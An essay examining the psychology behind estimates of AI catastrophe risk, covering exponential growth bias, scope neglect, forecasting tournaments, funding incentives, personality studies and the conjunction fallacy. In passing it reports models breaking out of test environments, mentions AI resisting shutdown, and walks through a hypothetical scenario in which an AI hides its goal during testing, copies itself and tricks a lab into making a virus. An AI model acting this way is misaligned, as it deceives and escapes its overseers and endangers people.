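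Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the experiment "seriously flawed". As Teichman and Zamir explain, the numbers don't follow an exact exponential function, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. A participant who guessed 1,000 may have been bad at compounding or may have doubted that pollution could rise another 170-fold.

Later experiments avoid this problem by telling people how the quantity grows. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days. These rates are the same, and both lead to about a million cases after 30 days. The median guess was 15,000 in the percentage group and 256,000 in the doubling group. Without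 compounding, the total would have been about 8,600, so the typical student in the percentage group allowed for very little compounding. Most of the students also expected the other participants to guess too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

Researchers disagree about what people do in their heads. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe people as applying a constant growth factor that is far too small. In their model, people typically act as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size, so someone watching a quantity double each period would expect it to grow by about 15% at most. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff instead treat each person's expectation as a mixture of the true curve and a straight line. For the quantity that doubles every six months, the expected value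 after five years would be

$$\alpha \times 1{,}024 + (1-\alpha) \times 16$$

where α is 1 for someone with no bias and 0 for someone who ignores compounding altogether. A person halfway between would expect 520. When another team asked participants how they had made their estimates, about a third had simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods.

The bias is hard to remove. Teichman and Zamir report that prizes for accuracy didn't help, and that economics and business students still made the error, though less than others did. Experience seems to help more. Israelis who had lived through hyperinflation estimated inflation better than Canadians did.

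Misjudging growth can also change what people want done. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, the guesses rose in a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did. In two further studies, people who read a short warning about the error, or who made their forecast in three-day steps, supported social distancing more than people who did neither.

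### Is AI progress exponential?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. It cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months, or more than triple each year. If the trend continues, AI in 2030 would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The paper adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

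The suggestion is reasonable, but none of the experiments was about AI. People who follow AI also often hear progress described in doubling times, which reduces the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked students about a slower-spreading disease, with cases doubling every eight days, the median guess was 15,000, slightly above the correct answer of about 13,000.

A more serious difficulty is that the experimenters knew what the curve was, whereas the shape of AI's curve is part of the dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reanalyzed data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and argues that capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019. They fitted an S-shaped curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, had already passed. They present this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts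 are, not as a forecast of their own. A standard S-shaped curve reaches its inflection point at half its final height, so if the fit is right, less than one doubling remains. That prediction can easily be tested within a few years.

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that an exponential trend must continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces this habit from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The argument is that the growth of computing power points to a general law of technological growth, which will hold indefinitely and must lead to runaway change. The case for AI risk doesn't depend on this law. Nick Bostrom, for example, takes superintelligence very seriously but rejects Vinge's argument.

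Exponential growth bias can also make people expect growth to last too long. In an experiment about duckweed growing on a pond, people underestimated how fast it spread and so overestimated how long it would take to cover the pond and stop growing. If AI progress depends on something limited, such as electricity, someone with this bias would expect AI to reach the limit later than it will.

### Scope neglect

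Scope neglect is the failure to care more about a problem when it is much larger. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people read that chlorinated drinking water caused either 0.004 or 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The second risk is about 600 times as large, but people would pay only four times as much to remove it ($15.23 instead of $3.78). In another study, changing the number of lives saved by a factor of ten had no effect.

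Other research suggests feelings about deaths follow a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of feeling. On that scale, the death of all eight billion people would feel only about a quarter worse than the death of 100 million, though 80 times as many people would die. The physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million".

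Yudkowsky thinks extinction is a special case because it seems to trigger a "different mode of thinking". He has noticed that people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea of extinction by saying that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He gives no experiment to support this observation.

Scope neglect affects how bad an outcome feels rather than how likely it seems, so it could lead someone to set the risk aside but can't explain why anyone thinks the risk is small. A person could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still feel little concern. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% needs some other explanation.

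The studies also measure what people would pay, which may be a poor guide to how much they think the deaths matter. Some psychologists think people pay for the warm feeling of having helped, and will pay about the same for it however many lives are involved. People who worry about AI may neglect numbers too. Someone horrified by the thought of extinction might feel no calmer on hearing that its probability was one in a million instead of one in ten.

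### Absurdity

Many people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe because it sounds ridiculous, just as Fermi rejected the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky also mentions Lord Kelvin, who concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth was less than 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. When an expert says "a million to one" without good statistics or a well-tested model, Yudkowsky thinks the real odds are more like 20 to 1.

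These stories are memorable because the ridiculous idea turned out to be right. Most ridiculous ideas are wrong, and nobody tells stories about the physicists who ignored a perpetual motion machine. Sounding absurd is therefore some evidence against a claim, but how much depends on what the claim conflicts with. A perpetual motion machine conflicts with laws that physicists have tested thoroughly, while an AI catastrophe conflicts mainly with expectations formed by daily life, which were no guide to nuclear weapons in 1938.

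A moderate forecast can also seem more mature than a dramatic one. Yudkowsky criticizes the journalist Joel Garreau for apparently finding it more mature to imagine machine intelligence rising slowly than very fast. Yudkowsky replies that the speed is a technical question and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". The same reply applies to anyone who says skeptics expect slow progress only because they lack imagination.

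### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on whether people underestimate AI progress comes from a forecasting tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-term questions. The tournament rewarded accuracy and giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. Participants made their last updates on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

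By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* concern AI. Three involve tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth involves the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

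| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. Outcomes that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at around 10% should happen about one time in ten. Here they happened four times out of four. But language models improved at all of these tasks for many of the same reasons, so the results are more like one or two surprises than four.

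*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other forecasting contests, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021 and did so again in the next two rounds. AI experts underestimated it even more, although they did better than the superforecasters in the tournament. Knowing about AI therefore doesn't reliably prevent this error.

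Extrapolating a trend in a straight line can mislead even people who follow it closely. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Many people expected real progress to take years, but OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% that December.

### What the tournament offers skeptics

The same tournament gives reason to doubt that people generally fail to imagine change, because its forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

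So the same people expected too little change in AI and too much in climate technology. A general inability to imagine change can't explain both errors. These people may have misjudged each technology for different reasons.

The typical forecaster also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

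Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks such as extinction, so neither side can use the overall scores to claim that better forecasters agree with it. Those scores covered hydrogen, bioweapons and other topics as well as AI, so short-term forecasts of AI may still be useful for judging AI risk. A later collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts looked directly for the sources of their disagreement.

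More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

People who worry about AI have often expected it too soon. Yudkowsky once forecast that someone would develop AI by 2025. A more recent case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, in which AI systems start creating ever smarter versions of themselves. In one ending, they kill all humans by mid-2030.

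By January 2026 the authors had moved their dates back. They now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that the authors' own timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* supports this, giving one author's median date for human-level AI as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November.

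In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The shift of about a year and a half took place in three months, so even someone known for expecting fast progress concluded that he had been expecting it too late. FutureSearch, a forecasting company with later dates, says the project's forecasters gradually moved toward its position during 2025, then quickly moved back in early 2026.

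*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress is going about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, events the scenario set for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. So far the scenario has run too fast, but by much less than its title date might suggest. Progress at that speed is also hard to reconcile with AI's growth having begun to level off by February 2026, when Ge and colleagues published their curve.

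The authors made this comparison themselves, so they are judging their own forecast. The comparison also covers only the part of the scenario whose predicted dates have passed, which is about how capable AI becomes. Being nearly right about that doesn't make them right about whether AI would turn on people.

### Fast progress and catastrophe

Someone's p(doom) depends on how likely they think very capable AI is to arrive and how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI far more capable than humans will arrive within twenty years, and a 2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If she ignores other ways AI could cause one, her p(doom) is 0.4%. She then learns about exponential growth bias, decides she has been wrongly assuming linear progress, and raises the 20% to 80%. Her p(doom) quadruples to 1.6%, which is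 still below the 5% that AI researchers typically give. If she had initially thought a catastrophe was 30% likely once such AI arrived, the same correction would have raised her p(doom) from 6% to 24%.

Many people expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. Sam Altman has written that technological progress follows an exponential curve and will produce an "unimaginably great" future. Moravec expected machines to replace us and was not very alarmed. Someone who expects slow progress can still worry that a small group will use AI to build a biological weapon, which may not require superintelligence.

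A failure of imagination can also distort the second part of the estimate, in either direction. One person can't imagine how a machine could defeat eight billion people, so she thinks a catastrophe is impossible even if the machine is much smarter than they are. Another imagines the AI of 2040 released into a world with today's computer security, laws and safety research. He fails to imagine that these protections could also improve by then, which makes his p(doom) too high.

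## How do stories, status, money and loyalty pull people toward each side?

People who find it hard to imagine a world with superhuman machines can picture one from films. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which researchers asked people what the term "AI" brought to mind, and most of them described watching science-fiction films. Films, ambitions, income and friends can all shape people's views of AI risk before they hear any arguments about it. Each can push people toward doom or dismissal, but researchers have measured far fewer of these effects than people assert.

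### Stories

The availability heuristic should make a robot uprising seem more likely to people who have seen one in a film. In *The Terminator*, the malevolent superintelligence Skynet sends killer robots after people, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that films like these have come to dominate the popular idea of machines surpassing us, although most essayists on the subject explicitly reject the robot uprising.

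The same films can make the idea look silly. A person can find no fault in the arguments and still reject the conclusion because it sounds like a movie plot, which is why some people who worry about AI avoid anything reminiscent of science fiction. Films can also lead people to look for the wrong danger. Someone who pictures Skynet may look for hatred in the machine, find none and stop worrying, even though the best-known argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the machine hating anyone.

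A vivid story can change opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI helped people imagine a long-term risk as an episode in their own lives. The two risks, which concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity, both came to feel closer. Attitudes to satellite cybersecurity shifted by 0.54 standard deviations compared with those of people given an ordinary vignette, but attitudes to science funding shifted by only 0.16. People may already have made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years.

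If that explanation is right, stories about AI extinction probably influenced people more before September 2026, when few had an opinion on the subject, than they do now. But neither risk in the experiment was an AI takeover, and people can feel that a risk is close without thinking it probable, so we can still only guess how films affect anyone's p(doom).

### Seeing enemies in the grass

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, suspects that apocalyptic thinking comes from an old habit of seeing hidden agents behind coincidences. In *AI Apocalypse Redux* (2026), he imagines Lucy, a primate in Africa three million years ago, hearing a rustle in the grass. If she mistakes the wind for a predator, she moves away and loses almost nothing, but if she mistakes a predator for the wind, it may eat her. Evolution therefore favored those who treated most rustles as predators, and their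 descendants still tend to do something similar. Shermer's recent example is a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, several banks and the agency that runs American air traffic control. Some people suspected a single culprit, perhaps an AI out of control, but he traces the outages to separate faults, such as a software bug and an overloaded network.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* applies the same idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It cites an experiment in which people who were told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces reported seeing them more than a third of the time. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Shermer quotes a related charge from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that tales of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence,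 and that intelligence need not come with any wish to dominate.

The evidence that people over-detect agents by default is weaker than the story about Lucy suggests. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, showed 74 people clips of moving dots and asked whether the dots formed a walking person, as they did in half of the clips. People leaned further toward no as the experimenters added visual noise, although they should have said yes more often if people see agents whenever the evidence is unclear. People told that 75% of the clips contained a walker did say yes more often than people told 25%. Belief in the supernatural, which the over-detection theory is supposed to explain, did not by itself predict how people answered.

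Dots on a screen are very different from AI, but if people mostly see the agents they expect, the bias can run in both directions. A teenager who grew up watching *The Terminator* may see a plot in a chatbot's odd reply, while a programmer who has spent twenty years working with software that only follows instructions may miss signs that a new system is pursuing a goal.

People who worry about AI can also use Lucy's story to support their side, because missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. Suppose that running away does her 1 unit of harm and being caught would do her 1,000. She should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, so she can run from nearly every rustle while believing, correctly, that nearly all of them are wind. This is a good argument for taking precautions against unlikely disasters, but not for a high p(doom). A person who adopts a high estimate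 because the stakes are high has made the mistake that Shermer describes.

The reply also depends on false alarms doing little harm. For Lucy, a false alarm means a short run, but slowing down AI for no reason could delay medicines that would have saved many lives. Someone using the argument has to compare that loss with the loss from a catastrophe, weighting each by its probability, so they still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

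Over-detection is also an awkward fit for AI because Lucy doesn't know whether anything is in the grass, whereas everyone agrees that AI systems exist and that some act on their own. By September 2026, two companies had reported their models breaking out of test environments. The dispute is over what more capable systems would do, and a habit of mistaking wind for predators explains little about that. Torres (2017) complained in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that an earlier article by Shermer had little or nothing to do with the actual problems of AI safety.

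### A self-driving car and a pre-driven car

Few people who believed in AI risk have examined their own motives in public. In 2019, a mathematician and computer scientist who had considered working on AI safety described becoming much more skeptical after finding three biases behind the belief: anchoring, misleading language and the wish for a meaningful life.

The skeptic proposed rewriting every sentence that describes a computer as if it had a mind. People who call a car "self-driving", the skeptic argued, trust it as they would trust a cab driver, who may make mistakes but means well and can think about an unfamiliar situation. If they called it "pre-driven", they would trust it as they trust a bridge, which does what its builders designed it to do and fails badly when something unforeseen happens. Similarly, the skeptic would replace "The neural network learned to recognize objects"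 with a statement that a fitted model sorts images much as the people who labeled them did. The skeptic had met no argument for AI risk that remained convincing after this kind of rewriting.

The exercise is useful because words like "wants" and "decides" can bring in human motives that nobody has argued for. But changing the words doesn't remove a danger that comes from what the machine does. We can describe a chess program as a procedure that picks moves with a high estimated chance of checkmate, rather than as something that wants to win in a human sense, and it will still beat us. Similarly, the argument that AI would resist a shutdown can be made without such words if the claim is that training favors procedures whose outputs keep the system running. Whether training does this depends on the machines, however we describe them.

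The "pre-driven" picture is also out of date. In it, the manufacturer writes the rules, but engineers train today's language models on examples and often can't say which rules the models have learned. The skeptic defended the picture by arguing that past and present systems are our only guide to future ones. By that standard, someone judging AI now should look at the systems of 2026 rather than those of 2019.

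### Saving the world

The wish for meaning is the more personal bias. Someone good at mathematics and computing can already expect money, respect and enjoyable work, but may still lack cosmic significance. Working on existential risk seems to offer it, because your work might make the difference between a lifeless universe and one full of happiness. The skeptic noticed wanting AI risk to be real for this reason and saw how easily the wish could influence the reasoning.

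This is an honest account of a real temptation, but it is one person's introspection, and people often misjudge why they believe things. It also describes only one flattering role. Someone can feel just as special as the clear-headed engineer who saw through the panic, or as the builder whose AI will cure cancer. The skeptic gave separate reasons for doubting AI risk itself, as anyone must, because when you discover that you believed something for bad reasons, you lose those reasons but learn nothing new about AI.

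Fear of ridicule works against the wish to be a hero. A young researcher who hears two famous speakers tell a conference that there is nothing to worry about may be too embarrassed to show the slides on extinction in her own talk. Afterward, she may decide that the speakers must know better and come to agree with them. In a group where everyone puts p(doom) above 50%, the same fear could silence someone whose figure is 2%. These accounts of how status affects opinions are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly confession and anecdote.

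### Older pain and lighter duties

*Consider chilling out in 2028* compares the LessWrong community's talk of danger to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Its author has belonged since 2011 to this community, which is centered on a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years. The author suspects that some members carry pain from before they could speak, and that it affects how they see everything. They can express it only by describing how doomed everyone is. When others agree, they feel a little heard, but nobody comforts them, so they have to raise the alarm again.

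The author hedges heavily, granting that AI poses a real problem, that the effect described may not exist, and that the idea would be hard to disprove. As a check, the author proposes reconsidering the focus on doom if the world at the start of 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025. One reader objected that most people with short timelines expect the decisive years to be around 2032 to 2037, so they also predict a quiet 2028. The check would count against those who expected a catastrophe by 2027 and hardly anyone else. It also couldn't detect the pain, since people who had happy infancies can be wrong about dates too.

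The essay also lists remarks the author hears in the community, including that there is no point in saving for retirement and that it may be wrong to have children who won't get to grow up. Critics sometimes say such pessimism attracts people because it excuses them from ordinary duties. That may be true of some people, but others take on more duties because of their pessimism, as Coxon did when he gave up equity to warn the public.

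Dismissal also offers an excuse, and a more complete one, because a person who believes that AI can't cause a catastrophe will see no duty to help prevent one. For Gowers, one reason to avoid the subject was the thought of what he would owe his grandson. No one has compared how often each excuse works, so neither side can yet claim that its opponents are the ones escaping their responsibilities.

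### Salaries and donations

People who build AI earn more if customers and governments feel safe, which gives them a reason to play down the risk. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in 2014, some of the best-known reassurance came from companies working on it. Shermer's 2017 column quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who replied that humans would notice the trouble and turn the computers off. It also quotes Andrew Ng, then a vice president at the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Employees may also keep quiet about their doubts. Ball recalls that Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

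Safety researchers and campaigners have the opposite interest, since they would lose grants and donations if everyone stopped worrying. According to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the community's basic strategy for two decades has been to frighten people into action, which often means giving money or frightening others. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, also argues that there are incentives for doomsaying, though DeepLearning.AI teaches people to use AI and so has its own incentive to calm them.

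Funding has also made people suspicious of research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, which is partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other groups that promote effective altruism. Many people in that movement, which tries to do the most good it can with money and careers, worry about AI, and the critics feared that the results leaned toward alarm. The funding alone doesn't show that the survey's wording or response rate was faulty, but both are worth checking because a funder could influence which questions a survey includes or who bothers to answer it.

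Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks everyone on its list who builds or funds AI systems. The mark is helpful, but readers can't tell from it which way to adjust an estimate. LeCun and Amodei both gave their figures while working for companies that profit from AI, yet Amodei's is at least 2,500 times as high. The two men were estimating different outcomes, but that can't plausibly explain the whole gap, and a shared interest in selling AI can't explain it either.

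### Doom as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies also profit from predictions of doom. Ball argues that the industry imposed the story of an existential threat on the public by cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations nobody else can understand. On this account, talk of danger advertises the product by implying that only special genius could make something so dangerous. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling". Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes him as saying that the companies "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless".

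The history counts against part of Ball's claim. He himself notes that people have voiced such warnings for years, notably Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's chapters on global risks appeared in 2008. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so these companies could have spread the story but not invented it. Ball also writes that the tech giants "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If they do, he is accusing them of self-deception rather than lying, and outsiders will find that much harder to prove or refute.

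A better test is what the people giving the warnings stand to lose. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Amodei's call in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. If he got his way, Anthropic would release better products later and let outsiders watch it work. Frightening the public also makes stricter rules more likely, since most Americans already favor them. A company that only wanted to look powerful could boast about its models without asking for these measures.

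Amodei's request may hurt Anthropic less than it appears to, however. He asks for limits on all the leading companies, and if they all slow down together, Anthropic loses no ground to its rivals. Large companies can also afford safety rules that might ruin a small competitor. And asking for limits does a company little harm until someone imposes them. Newport's complaint about acting helpless would apply to any company that urged the whole industry to slow down while continuing at full speed itself.

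So the advertising theory explains vague talk about terrifying power fairly well, but it explains requests for inspectors less well. Companies would give stronger evidence of sincerity if they stood by their warnings when doing so hurt them. For instance, they could delay a profitable model without waiting for rivals to do the same, or tell their investors what they tell the newspapers. The evidence of sincerity is already somewhat better for individuals such as Coxon.

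*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested one alleged benefit to AI companies of talk about extinction, that it distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three experiments, 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. SciTechDaily reports that participants worried more about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about distant threats, and remained alert to those problems even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is direct evidence against the distraction premise, which Swoboda and colleagues had disputed on other grounds. But the experiments tested ordinary readers, and talk of extinction might still draw legislators with little time for AI away from its present harms.

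### Loyalty

Views on a risk can also show which group a person belongs to. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan argues that people reason in ways that protect their standing in their groups, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he can lose his friends over the wrong opinion, so it can be in his interest to believe what they believe.

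His best-known experiment gave 1,111 Americans a small arithmetic problem. Some participants read that among patients who used a skin cream for rashes, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients did worse with the cream, since 75% of its users improved compared with 84% of the others, but it can look effective because 223 is the largest number. People with better number skills got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities and not in others. In that version, number skills helped people mostly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate conservatives and liberals disagreed more than the least numerate did.

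If that result held for AI, learning more about the subject would drive the two sides further apart. But attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Critics also question the interpretation. Someone with good grounds for thinking that handgun bans fail will naturally double-check a table that seems to show they work, and group loyalty may have nothing to do with it. It is still plausible that people go easier on evidence that suits their side, but it is doubtful that clever people do this more than others.

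Loyalty can influence views on AI only where groups have taken sides. American liberals and conservatives may be starting to do so, since YouGov's surveys show a growing gap between them. Outside party politics, nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, observes that the scientifically literate people who fear climate catastrophe and those who fear AI catastrophe are "two almost completely distinct groups". If that is true, it suggests that people pick up their fears partly from those around them, because the evidence on both dangers is available to everyone. But nescio13 cites no survey to support this observation.

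Labels help turn an estimate of risk into membership of a side. Critics call people who worry about AI risk "doomers", and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper *AI Risk Denialism* (cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Someone who puts the risk at 5% could be a doomer to one audience and a denier to another. Both words imply that the argument is over and that only the other side's psychology needs explaining. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* openly takes this approach when it asks why so many intelligent people would gather around "an unreasonable position". It suggests that a general foreboding about the future combines with motivated reasoning. That might explain the belief if it were unreasonable, but it can't help show that the belief is unreasonable.

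### Personality

Psychologists have measured personality more carefully than any of these other influences, but they have rarely also asked the people they tested how likely a catastrophe is. Most use the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset).

The study closest to the subject is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans, about half of whom first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favorably, while neurotic or lonely participants tended to view it less favorably. Hedrih (2026) covered the study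 for the psychology news site PsyPost in March 2026, in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

The headline is in the present tense, but the answers date from June 2023, so they are weak evidence of opinion since September 2026. Like Quinnipiac's question, the statements measure worry rather than estimates of probability, and neurotic people worry more about most things.

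Other studies agree only in part:

- Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. Religious people and people who couldn't program expected worse consequences. Political orientation made no significant difference, but the sample was small and leaned left.
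- *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that more extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Earlier research had found introverts more positive about AI.
- *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* linked neuroticism to negative attitudes, as Guingrich and Graziano did, but also linked agreeableness to them, which is the opposite of their result.

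Some of the conflict may come from how researchers score their questionnaires. In *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study of 253 Chinese students, neuroticism had a correlation of −0.26 with scores on the negative attitudes scale. If a high score means a more negative view, anxious students were less negative about AI. If it means a more forgiving view, as it does on some questionnaires, they were more negative. The second reading would help explain why agreeable and open students scored higher on both the positive and the negative scales. Either way, a correlation of that size accounts for about 7% of the differences in students' scores.

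Psychologists have also tried to measure a bias toward dismissal. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces a scale for overly optimistic views that neglect AI's dangers, and reports answers from 543 people in several countries. Scores on the scale overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. The scale may therefore mostly detect people who like AI, including some who have considered its dangers carefully.

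None of these studies can show whether personality biases a person's estimate of the risk. An anxious person might exaggerate a small danger or notice a real one that calm people overlook, and either would produce the same correlation. Forecasting tournaments offer a way to find out, because organizers can check participants' predictions about AI against events. If organizers also gave participants a personality questionnaire, they could see whether anxious forecasters overestimate what AI will do or calm ones underestimate it.

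## How do people misjudge the probability of a catastrophe that needs many steps?

Anxious people and calm people can both misjudge the probability of a catastrophe that needs many steps. The usual argument for AI risk has several steps, so estimating the probability of catastrophe requires combining the chances of all of them. A vivid story can make the combination seem more likely than its parts allow, and a long list of steps can make it seem far less likely than it is.

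### Linda the bank teller

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 88 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. Yudkowsky reports that 89% of them ranked Linda being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller.

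The students can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true is never higher than the probability of either one, and people who forget this commit the conjunction fallacy. The students seem to have judged how well each statement matched the description instead of how likely it was.

Perhaps some of them took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided that problem in another experiment by asking 125 students to bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, presumably because it had more green. But the longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the front, so whenever the longer one comes up, the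 shorter one does too.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. An invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so the story is easier to believe even though the extra event makes it less probable.

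### A story in six steps

Suppose someone explains how AI could kill everyone. A company builds an AI that can outthink its engineers. The AI has a goal they didn't intend, hides this during testing and copies itself onto other computers. It then tricks a laboratory into making a deadly virus, and nobody stops the virus in time. A listener who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, may feel that the whole story is about 80% likely, but its probability is 26%, which is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times. If she thinks each step is 50% likely, the probability is under 2%.

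| Probability of each step | All of 3 steps | All of 6 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, however gripping it is. But the claim that AI will kill everyone can still be much more probable than any one story about how it happens.

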